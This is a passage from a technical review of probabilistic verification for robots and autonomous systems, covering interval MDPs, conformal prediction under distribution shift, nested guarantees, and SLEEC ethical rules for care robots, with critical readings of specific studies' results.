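(na + k)/(n + N) to (nb + k)/(n + N)

With a prior range of 1 to 20 per cent, a strength of 10 and 3 drops in 100 trials, the new range is 2.8 to 4.5 per cent. This is far narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval, but it can easily exclude the true rate. A robot with a true drop rate of 6 per cent would drop three or fewer objects in 100 trials about 14 per cent of the time. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that a model learned in this way is not guaranteed to contain the true one, but reports that the method gives tighter ranges and has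 remained sound in experiments. Its own experiments used a prior strength of zero. Taken literally, the formula then gives the single value k/N instead of a range as soon as there are any data.

When new data fall outside the prior range, the 2022 method can also use a lower prior strength, so that the old belief counts for less. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) adapts the method to learn models for runtime monitors. This kind of updating seems useful when a system has to act before it has much data, as long as nobody presents the range as a 95 per cent guarantee.

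### From a drone to an interval model

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so engineers first have to turn them into a finite set of states. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) do this in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* for systems with both random noise and imprecisely known parameters. In one example, a drone flies in the wind, and its mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. They treat the wind as aleatory uncertainty and sample it, but they require the guarantee to hold for every mass in the range.

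The method divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions and treats each region as a state. Each action steers the drone towards a particular target region. The method calculates the necessary thrust as if the drone's mass were exactly 1 kilogram and there were no wind, then corrects for both simplifications. Because the drone's mass and its position within the starting region are unknown, each wind sample produces a box of possible end points. The share of boxes that lie entirely inside a region gives a lower bound on the probability of ending there, and the share that at least touch the region gives an upper bound. More wind samples reduce the statistical error in both shares, but shrinking the boxes requires weighing the drone or using smaller regions.

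Both bounds also need a margin for sampling error. For the upper bound, this margin is

√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

where N is the number of samples and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With L regions and M actions there are at most LM different ranges with two bounds each, so the chance of any error is at most 2βLM. The drone model had 480 regions and 20,000 samples. If it also had 480 actions, there would be about 460,000 bounds. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them, β has to be about one in nine million, which makes the margin 2 percentage points. For a single bound with β at 2.5 per cent, it would be about 1 point.

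The drone had to reach a certain position within 12 time steps without exceeding a speed limit. Badings and colleagues computed a guaranteed probability of success for every starting state, then simulated flights with different masses to see whether the robust controller achieved it. They set the wind almost to zero to isolate the effect of the mass. For comparison, they built a second controller that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kilogram. When the mass was at the limits of its permitted range, the second controller fell short of its guarantee in 6 per cent of cases. The robust controller met its guarantee from every starting state.

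It also did so for masses well outside the permitted range, which suggests that the guarantees were more conservative than necessary. The simulated flights used the same equations as the controller, so they could confirm that the method handles an unknown mass correctly, but not that the equations describe a real drone. Computing the controller took about 3 seconds.

### When a probability might be zero

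Reaching a goal once is a simple specification for a robot. For more demanding specifications, such as "return to the charging dock again and again, and never get stuck", it can matter a great deal whether a probability's range includes zero.

Suppose a robot finds its dock with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 each time it searches a room. If it keeps searching, it is certain to find the dock eventually, and in the worst case it needs 100 searches on average. If the range is 0 to 0.1 instead, the probability could be zero in every search, so the guaranteed probability of ever finding the dock drops from 1 to 0.

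Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call a model stable if nature cannot remove any transition in this way. In a stable model, the existing transitions are enough to determine the states from which the robot can be certain of success and those from which it has no chance. Ordinary MDP methods can therefore find these states, and the robust Bellman equation can handle the remaining problem of reaching the states where success is certain. In an unstable model, nature can change which transitions exist as well as their probabilities. The tool then has to solve a more general game and translate the specification into a stricter and possibly much larger automaton, a machine that tracks whether a run is satisfying the formula.

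Bahmani and colleagues tested two algorithms on stable models of a drone and a space shuttle. The drone models had up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and the shuttle models up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. Both algorithms could handle models of this size. Earlier work had a serious bottleneck because it could require listing all of nature's extreme choices, and an action with 21 possible next states can have almost 3.9 million of these. One of the two algorithms avoids this by fixing nature's choices, finding the robot's best reply, updating nature's choices with the greedy step and repeating.

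The intervals learned from data are often unstable, because the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for an event that has never occurred is zero. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a common remedy: assume that the possible next states are known, and replace each zero with a very small positive number. This can raise the guaranteed probability that something eventually happens from 0 to 1, so the guarantee may rest entirely on an assumption that no data support. If the small number is one in a million, the event may also take a million searches to occur.

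### Several agents at once

Verification may also have to account for the choices of other drivers, pilots and robots. For example, an engineer might want a drone to reach its target with probability at least 0.95 whatever nearby aircraft do. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends interval models to two players who act at the same time. If the players have opposite aims, the analysis assumes the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for the player who needs the guarantee. This is equivalent to letting the opponent choose them, so the calculation becomes an ordinary game between two sides.

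The problem is harder when each player has its own aim. He and Parker look for a robust Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could gain by changing its own, whichever permitted probabilities are true. Nature picks the probabilities that minimise the players' combined success. Even if every choice of probabilities has an equilibrium, there may be no robust one, because the equilibrium may differ from one choice to another. If no robust equilibrium exists, the algorithm stops without an answer.

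He and Parker tested their method on benchmark games, replacing each probability in most of them with a range extending 0.01 on either side. In games with opposed players, the ranges at most roughly doubled the computing time, and the method solved games with over 2 million states. In games where the players had separate aims, the largest it solved within two hours had about 0.4 million states. In one game with separate aims, two robots have to reach their goals on a grid without colliding, and the result is the sum of their success probabilities, so the maximum is 2. On the largest grid, allowing for an error of one percentage point per transition lowered the guaranteed sum by nearly a fifth, from 0.49 to 0.40, and increased the computing time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

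The ranges were chosen for the test and did not come from data. The method also ignores links between nature's choices. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says it is too early to allow even the milder kind of link, between actions in the same state, when there are several agents.

### Keeping the dependencies

Probably the most common objection to interval models is that they combine worst cases that could never occur together. This lowered the guaranteed value for the drone in the steady wind by 13 percentage points on a trip with only two legs, and the loss can grow with the length of the task. In a large model, the guaranteed value may be too low to be of any use to engineers.

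Parametric models are one answer. In these, formulas containing shared unknowns replace the separate ranges. Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through is a weighted average of the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. Suppose the formulas for three positions are:

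- Position A: 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂
- Position B: 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂
- Position C: 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂

If data give a range of 0.70 to 0.80 at A and 0.50 to 0.60 at B, the probability at C must be between 0.60 and 0.70, because the third formula is the average of the first two. If the rover had never been to C, an interval model would allow any value from 0 to 1 there. The parametric model also rules out many combinations that an interval model would allow, such as the lowest values at A and B together with the highest at C.

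Solving such a model exactly is NP-hard in general because the unknown probabilities in different states are linked. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace the exact set of permitted probabilities with larger sets that are easier to handle. The guarantee remains valid because the larger sets contain every possibility in the exact one. Engineers can choose how much precision to give up for speed. The team reports much tighter estimates than ordinary interval learning produces.

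The improvement depends on the formulas being correct. If a dust storm blocks both channels at certain positions, the known weights are wrong, and the narrow range at C may exclude the true value, which the wide interval would have contained. In the NRC's terms, the method reduces parameter uncertainty but relies more heavily on the form of the model.

Another way to avoid extreme pessimism is to use information about how likely different conditions are. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone whose transition probabilities depend on the weather. With historical weather records, engineers can look for a policy that is safe on, say, 99 per cent of days, without allowing for the worst imaginable storm. They also have to decide whether the drone can check the weather before it takes off. If it can, it may use a different policy each day, and finding a policy for known weather is usually easier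 than finding one for all weathers. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 1 per cent of days, so this approach makes most sense where the operator can keep the drone on the ground on those days.

### The growth in states

Dividing a continuous system into regions takes far more computation as the number of quantities grows. With 20 bands for each quantity, two quantities give 400 regions, three give 8,000 and ten give about 10 trillion. Badings and colleagues used a grid of 8,000 regions to control the concentration of an anaesthetic in three parts of a patient's body. They also studied a five-room building with ten quantities, the temperatures of the rooms and their radiators, but even two rooms together caused a memory error on their coarsest grid.

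They therefore analysed each room separately and treated the heat from neighbouring rooms as another uncertain influence. All rooms are supposed to stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, so a neighbour can be at most 5 degrees warmer or colder. The amount of computation now grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. However, the analysis of each room assumes that its neighbours stay within their limits, which is a circular assume-guarantee contract. Since each room stays within its limits only with some probability, a claim about the whole building has to allow for a failure in any room.

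For one room on the finest grid, including uncertainty about the radiators' output raised the number of transitions from 52 million to 82 million and the computing time from about 5 minutes to 8. The uncertainty is given as 10 per cent either way in the paper's main text, but 20 per cent in its appendix. Including it added fairly little computing time. Most of the time was due to the fine grid, which the team needed because coarser grids gave weaker guarantees.

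### Events that are missing from the model

Confidence intervals account for sampling error in a model's transition probabilities, but not for transitions that the model leaves out. The first formal model of BERT 2 had no transition for a dropped leg, and putting ranges around its sensor probabilities would not have added one.

Learning a model from data can make such omissions harder to notice. Bahmani and colleagues point out that models built this way are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. A transition that nobody has observed may be absent from the model, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. This makes the model easier to solve, but it may leave out a rare and dangerous event. Methods that start with a range of 0 to 1 for every possible transition avoid this mistake, but only for states that someone has thought to list.

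One partial remedy is to add a state for "anything else" and count it as a failure, so that verification no longer assumes the listed outcomes are the only ones possible. Badings and colleagues similarly treat all positions and speeds outside their grid as a single dead end. Suppose that nothing unlisted happened in the 750 attempts in the corridor. The chance of such an event is then below 0.4 per cent per attempt, with 95 per cent confidence. Including it lowers the guaranteed probability of success only slightly, from 0.934 to about 0.926.

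This works only if the people who record the trials notice unlisted events and write them down. The 0.4 per cent limit also applies only to the conditions of the trials, which might have been run on a dry floor in an empty building.

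## Does a guarantee still hold in a new environment?

The corridor robot's guarantee of 93 per cent assumes, among other things, that the chance of a fall on each attempt is between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent. Suppose its owner moves it to a building with polished floors, where that chance is 10 per cent and the chance of docking is still 50 per cent. The robot now succeeds in only about 83 per cent of runs (0.50/0.60), although the proof contains no mistake.

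The robot may still be safe when the assumption fails. On thick carpet the chance of a fall might be 0.1 per cent, which is also outside the range, but the robot would succeed almost every time. Engineers can't use the old proof to tell the carpet from the polished floor, so they need some evidence about the new building.

### Checking an old model against new data

Peper and colleagues propose a way to combine such evidence with an existing proof, for robots that rely on cameras. They assume that engineers know the controller and how the robot moves, so only the perception software's estimate of the robot's state is uncertain.

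Engineers divide the possible states into tiles, place the robot in each tile many times and record the estimates. They then compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for how often each estimate occurs and use them to build an interval MDP. A model checker computes the worst-case probability of success from this model.

In the last step, the engineers start with a uniform prior for each tile, which treats every combination of error probabilities as equally likely, and update it with estimates from the new environment. They then calculate the posterior probability that the new error probabilities lie within the old intervals. As an invented example, suppose the old interval for large errors in one tile is 5 to 15 per cent. If 10 of 100 new estimates have large errors, the posterior probability that the true rate lies in that interval is about 0.9. With 30 large errors, it is practically zero.

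With no large errors, it is also below 0.01. The calculation measures how similar the new environment is to the old one, so better lighting could cause the check to fail, just as fog could.

### The nested guarantee

For the original environment, the result is one probability inside another:

Pr over data [ Pr over runs (the run meets the requirement) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

In words, with probability at least 1 − α, the engineers have collected data that lead to a true claim, and the claim is that at least a share 1 − β of runs will meet the requirement. For the new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α, and the inner probability refers to runs there. (The printed theorem names the original system in that place, but its proof concerns the new one.)

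| Number | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| α | Chance that the original data give intervals that miss the true probabilities | The engineers choose it |
| β | Largest share of runs that can fail if the probabilities lie within the intervals | The model checker |
| γ | Remaining doubt about whether the new environment lies within the intervals | The new data and the prior |

The outer probability means something different in each version. α describes how often the procedure would go wrong if engineers repeated it many times, whereas γ is a degree of belief that depends on the prior.

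Keeping β and γ separate is useful because engineers reduce them in different ways. A large β may mean that the robot needs a better camera, while a large γ may mean that the engineers need more data or a new model. Engineers can also lower γ by accepting a higher β. A smaller α widens the intervals, so a new environment is more likely to fit inside them, but the model checker must then account for worse cases. Intervals from 0 to 1 would fit every environment but would usually provide no guarantee.

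### What the experiments tested

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to come within 2 units of a waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The robot's own position was known, but its estimates of the waypoint's position were noisy. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates for each, and about 16,000 transitions. With α at 0.05, the verified probability of success ranged from 0.69 for a start in the far corner to 0.84 for one near the waypoint.

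Peper and colleagues then shifted the environment by adding a constant error to the estimates, and collected 1,000 runs for each data set.

| Environment | Successful runs | Validation confidence (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four data sets | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Shifted, ten data sets | 2.5–50.5% | 0.0000 |

The confidence values separate the two groups perfectly, but this was an easy test. The team counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below 0.58, the bottom of the range that the model checker allowed. They left out smaller shifts because they could not label them as shifted or not. In all ten shifted environments, the robot failed about half the time or more, which anyone would have noticed after watching a few dozen runs. It would be more useful to detect a drop in the success rate from 100 to 90 per cent, but the experiment did not include one.

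The second experiment used the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and the verified probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991. But in both starting states that the paper reports, the car is already on the final slope and moving uphill at or near top speed. Under the benchmark's standard equations, it would reach the goal within five steps even in full reverse, so the 0.9991 figure is almost no evidence about the vision network. The validation images also had the same noise level as the original ones, so this experiment did not test a shift.

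### Loose bounds and a generous average

All 4,000 validation runs in the original environment succeeded, but the verified bound was as low as 0.69. The bound is valid but loose because only about a fifth of all transitions found in the model or the real system appeared in both, so the model checker had to allow for many movements that never happen.

The bound also depends heavily on the size of the tiles, which has nothing to do with how safe the robot is.

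| Tile width | Verified probability of success | Validation confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Reducing the width from 0.8 to 0.75 raised the bound tenfold. The last row is puzzling because the main experiment used the same tile width and α but got 0.69 to 0.84. The paper gives two different noise settings for the original environment, which may explain the difference.

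A more serious problem is that the theorem requires every tile to lie within its intervals, but the reported validation confidences are medians over the tiles. A median of 0.7 is possible even if the confidence is zero in almost half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little new data get very low values, and they call the lowest value over all tiles the conservative choice. Even the lowest value is too high, because each tile has its own prior and its own data, so the probability that they all conform is the product of the separate confidences. For ten tiles at 0.75 each, the product is under 0.06, and for 576 tiles it is practically zero. The experiments therefore don't support a nested guarantee with a confidence of 0.65 to 0.78.

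The original guarantee has a similar gap because the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the 576 tiles. The chance that at least one interval misses the true value can therefore be far above α.

The theorem's condition is stricter than safety requires, because a change in a tile the robot never enters does no harm. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing future checks on the tiles that matter most to the verified result, which seems like the right fix.

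A simpler method is to count successes in the new environment. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) recertifies a controller using runs from the conditions in which it will work. By its formula, 1,000 runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 99.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which is far stronger than the "at least 69 per cent" from the same number of runs. Checking the old model makes more sense when trial runs would be dangerous, because it needs only pairs of true and estimated states, which engineers could collect while a person drives.

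### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not need a model of the environment. It uses a predictor's past errors to calculate a margin that should cover the next error with a chosen probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use for autonomous systems.

Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and engineers have measured the prediction error in 19 past cases. They want a margin that covers the next error with probability 90 per cent. They sort the errors and take the one in position

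p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

where K is the number of past cases, δ is the permitted chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. If the three largest errors are 0.7, 0.8 and 1.3 metres, the 18th smallest is 0.8 metres. The car then keeps clear of a circle with that radius around the predicted position.

This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. The argument holds for any predictor, though an inaccurate one leads to large margins. A 90 per cent margin needs at least 9 past cases, and a 99 per cent margin needs at least 99.

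The argument needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 errors is equally likely. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy this. If the 19 past cases come from summer and the next one from a snowstorm, the new error is more likely to be the largest, and the 90 per cent guarantee no longer follows.

Even without a shift, the 90 per cent is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. About one set in twenty gives a margin that covers less than 77 per cent of future errors if the set has 19 cases, or less than 88 per cent if it has 999. A stricter version of the method gives a nested guarantee, with one probability for the calibration data and another for the new case. With 999 cases, engineers who want to be 95 per cent sure of covering 90 per cent of errors would calibrate for about 94 per cent.

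A robot makes many predictions in a run, so a margin that covers each one separately may still fail at some point. Dividing the permitted failure probability among 90 time steps would require at least 1,799 calibration runs for an overall coverage of 95 per cent. The usual solution is to calculate one score for each run, such as its largest prediction error, and calibrate on those scores.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combined conformal margins with a proof. They bounded the vision network's error in the mountain car, then calculated every state the car could reach if the error stayed within the bounds. Their car started at rest in the valley, so the result covers the difficult part of the task. Because the network's errors varied with the car's position, they used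 separate bounds for up to seven regions. With a target of 95 per cent, the bounds held throughout 94.7 to 96.1 per cent of 2,000 new simulated runs. The sets of reachable states were up to a fifth smaller than with the best bounds based on time alone, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

The network was trained on clear images, and the team blurred the images in both the calibration runs and the test runs to represent a shift. The guarantee therefore covers a change that happened after training but before calibration. If the images became even blurrier, the engineers would have to calibrate again.

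### When the new cases differ from the old ones

If engineers can bound the size of a shift, they can enlarge the margin to allow for it. One measure of size is the total variation distance ρ, the largest change in the probability of any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of size ρ lowers coverage, the share of new cases that the margin covers, by at most ρ. For a shift of 5 percentage points, the engineers in the pedestrian example would calibrate for 95 per cent to be sure of 90, using the 19th smallest error, 1.3 metres, as the margin. For a shift of 10 points, they would have to calibrate for 100 per cent, which no finite margin can guarantee.

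Someone still has to supply a value for ρ. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge, and they estimate it using something the car can observe. In their simulation, a car shared a corridor with two other agents whose destinations varied across ten environments. The car measured how fast the others moved sideways, and a generative model produced typical prediction errors for that speed. The team then added an allowance for the model's inaccuracy.

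Margins calibrated in a single environment led to frequent collisions when the car planned its whole route at the start. Margins based only on the generated errors also led to some collisions. With the extra allowance, coverage reached its 90 per cent target in all ten environments and the car almost never collided. Replanning during the run prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate doesn't by itself show that the margins were right.

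The generative model was trained on five of the ten environments, and four of the other five lay between them, so the results mostly concern interpolation between familiar conditions. They also depend on the observed quantity capturing what has changed. If the other agents kept the same sideways speed but began to brake without warning, the car would generate errors for the wrong environment.

Another remedy is to give some calibration cases more weight. If a car will drive at night more often than it did during calibration, engineers can count the night cases more heavily. This is valid if only the share of night driving has changed and night driving itself is the same as before. When the weights are uncertain, *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) widens the predictions to allow for that uncertainty.

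*Available Guardrails* (2026) tests reweighting on classifiers that may decline to answer. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 per cent, the precision of its answers fell to 75 per cent. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting does not help if the correct answers change while the inputs look the same. Fresh labelled data can help, but recalibration after a 10 per cent change of this kind made the system decline every request.

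Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. It enlarges the margin after each miss and shrinks it slightly after each success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target. This guarantee covers only the average, so a car could miss several pedestrians in a row on the first icy morning and still meet the target if it missed few enough over the following month.

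### When the robot causes the shift

A car's own behaviour can also change its environment. Engineers might collect data on how pedestrians cross in front of a slow, cautious car, find that a small margin is enough, and let the car drive faster. Pedestrians then behave differently, so the data no longer apply. New data would lead to another margin, which would change the driving again.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle in small steps. Suppose the car starts with a margin of 2 metres, and the data show that 1.2 metres would have been enough. If the planned change in driving could alter a pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, the next margin is 1.5 metres. The engineers collect new data with that margin and repeat. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*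 (2026) makes a similar allowance when several agents update their margins.

The guarantee for each step relies on a known limit on how strongly people react to a change in the car's controls. In a simulation, the programmers can calculate that limit from the equations they wrote. For real pedestrians, it would have to come from experiments or a cautious guess, and a child who runs after a ball may exceed it.

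### What published guarantees assume

All these methods replace the assumption that nothing has changed with a weaker one, such as a limit on the size of the change. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024 to find out which assumptions guarantees usually depend on. It extracts 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and labels each assumption with one or more types.

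| Type of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model and its accuracy | 53.8% |
| The surroundings, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physics, actuators, timing and starting states | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27 per cent. Safety guarantees relied on assumptions about perception less often than claims about performance or feasibility did, even though a safe plan can fail if the system misses an obstacle. Papers also rarely stated assumptions specific to neural networks, even when the system contained a neural network.

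Li and colleagues counted which assumptions the papers state, but did not measure how often anyone checked them against a real system. They observe that authors rarely write assumptions precisely enough to test. The low share for perception may also partly reflect page limits or the choice of papers, since a general statement that the model is accurate can include an assumption about sensors. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a generative model to represent the camera and scene, and acknowledges more explicitly that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as that model is faithful.

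Li and colleagues recommend that authors report uncertainty in the nested form and show how their results change when the assumptions are weakened. Ruchkin co-wrote this paper as well as the papers by Peper and Geng, so their shared preference for nested guarantees is not independent support. Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only for certain starting states, and they want authors to describe those states and vary them. In Peper and colleagues' mountain car experiment, one more start at the bottom of the valley would have been more informative than the two on the final slope.

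## How can requirements that depend on context be made checkable?

Context can change what a system should do, as well as how well it performs. A care robot should normally open the curtains when a patient asks, but not if the patient is undressed. No tool can check "respect the patient", so engineers have to replace it with functional requirements that distinguish the two cases. Leahy and colleagues admit that "reasonable" behaviour, which people usually recognise easily, is very hard to specify this way.

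### From a principle to a rule

One way to make context-dependent requirements checkable is to write them as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot fetches ingredients for a pasta dish and can call for help after a fall.

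Engineers first list what the robot can detect and do. Together with ethicists, lawyers and users, they then choose a proxy for each principle, meaning something the robot can observe or do that stands in for it. For the principle of autonomy, the proxy is whether the user assents to a call for help, which the robot checks by speech recognition. This leads to a rule with four parts:

- Trigger: the robot detects a person on the floor.
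- Response: it calls emergency support.
- Deadline: within 4 minutes.
- Exception: unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that such rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions and leave its overall goals to other parts of the design. The choice of proxy matters a great deal because the tools check only the proxy, and a proxy such as assent to a phone call covers only a small part of what most people mean by autonomy.

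### A rule with two exceptions

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates a rule about curtains into logic. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it leaves them closed and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

The translation depends on the meaning of "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" tells us that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. It does not strictly rule out that she joins remotely from Rome. An exception with no instructions attached therefore leaves the robot free to do anything. The words "in which case" fill the gap, so "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" becomes

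(¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

For the curtain rule, let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be the obligation to open the curtains, n the obligation not to open them and s the obligation to explain. For an undressed user, the second exception gives

(¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (h → o)

Adding the first exception and the trigger gives the whole rule:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

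If the robot observes that a calm, undressed user has asked it to open the curtains, a standard solver derives n and s, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. In the worst case, the time needed to work out what a set of such rules implies may grow exponentially with the size of the set.

Engineers can still miss a conflict between rules after translating them correctly. In this formula, o and n are separate variables, so if one rule implies o and another implies n, the solver finds no contradiction unless someone adds ¬(o ∧ n).

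A list of exceptions can also be read in more than one way. In the formula above, the second exception matters only if the first one applies. In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues use, any exception whose condition is true overrides the basic response. Both readings give the same result for the curtains. But suppose the last exception required the robot to call a nurse instead, and a dressed but distressed user asked for the curtains to be opened. The robot would open them under the first reading and call the nurse under the second. A proof about one reading does not cover the other, so whoever wrote the English sentence has to decide which one they meant.

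### When two rules conflict

The home-care robot has a second rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, it must call emergency support within 2 minutes. Suppose a user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. The fall rule forbids a call until minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute t, the smoke rule requires a call between t and t + 2. The ban covers this whole period if

t + 2 ≤ 4

so if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules. (Calinescu and colleagues give three minutes, which does not match the limits in their own rules.)

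They suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute, which always leaves time for a call if the alarm sounds after the fall. But if the alarm sounds a minute and a half before the fall and the robot has not yet called, the call is due half a minute after the fall, while the ban is still in force. Calling as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this conflict, but the rules do not require it. The shorter ban also weakens the user's refusal, because the rule no longer stops the robot from calling after one minute. An explicit exception for smoke would be a better repair. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority in their description of the robot's software, but not in the written rules.

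The fall rule also fails when the user is unconscious and cannot assent, because the robot must then not call for help when it is needed most. The measure behind the rule has only two values, assent and no assent, so silence counts as a refusal even though the robot does not know what the user wants. In the revised rule, the ban applies only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

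### Checking whole rule sets

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that searches for such faults automatically. It translates the rules into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether a certain kind of behaviour (a timed sequence of events and observations) is possible. The table shows the faults the tool searches for and how many it found in nine rule sets.

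| Fault | What the solver looks for | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | A rule that can never be triggered without breaking some rule | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | A situation in which a required action is blocked | 20 |
| Redundancy | A rule that the robot cannot break while it obeys the others | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | A desired behaviour that the rules make impossible | 2 |
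| Insufficiency | An undesired behaviour that the rules allow | 38 |

Conflicts that arise only in some situations are the hardest to find, because the solver must find a sequence of events after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. The tool simplifies the search by looking for actions that are banned for the whole period in which they are due, as with the fall and the smoke alarm. Every conflict it reports is real, but it can miss more indirect ones.

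Several rules together can also make another rule redundant. Suppose a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two other rules require it to signal as soon as it gets the request, and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The first rule is then redundant, but it would not be if the 20 minutes became 40. SLEEC-TK, another tool that Calinescu and colleagues describe, would miss this redundancy because it uses a model checker to compare rules in pairs, and neither of the other two rules implies the first on its own.

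Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote the 233 rules that Feng and colleagues checked. The rules covered nine systems, including a robot that dresses patients and a drone that looks for tree diseases. Each rule set had between 15 and 39 rules, and the tool checked each set in less than 50 seconds on a laptop.

The counts in the table add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. More than half were gaps, where the rules allowed something undesirable. The rule writers dismissed six other reports as false alarms, all of them reports of gaps. They added a rule in 60 per cent of their repairs. A new rule can create a conflict, so the checks have to be repeated. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts first. The later checks exclude situations in which rules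 conflict, so they could miss a gap there.

The tool found faults that the rule writers had missed when they reviewed the rules by hand, but the results do not show how many faults the tool itself missed. The study had no comparison group, and the rule writers were co-authors of the paper, though they did not help develop the tool. The check for gaps works only if someone has already listed the undesired behaviour.

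Once the rules are in order, engineers still have to verify that the robot obeys them. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the designers had let the home-care robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. A model checker found a run in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took five minutes to call for help when the rule allows four.

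### Which rule should give way?

Exceptions can resolve conflicts that people foresee, but sometimes every available action breaks a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy dealt with this. In a rulebook, each rule scores every outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to people, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

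The rules also have an order of priority, which may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r,

r(x) > r(y) implies that r′(x) < r′(y) for some rule r′ that ranks above r

In words, x may break a rule more seriously than y does only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose a parked van blocks the lane. The car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane marking to leave more room. If the most important rule is not to stay blocked, waiting is the worst option. If nobody has ranked "keep your distance from obstacles" against "stay in your lane", the other two options are not comparable and the planner may choose either. The car crosses the marking if distance ranks higher and squeezes past if lane keeping does.

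A strict ranking allows no trade-offs. If lane keeping ranks above keeping distance, a car will pass 5 centimetres from a cyclist to avoid putting a wheel 1 centimetre over the line. Designers can instead give the two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum, but then they have to choose the weights. Equal rank is different from no ranking, and *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the same distinction when it applies rulebooks to vehicle control.

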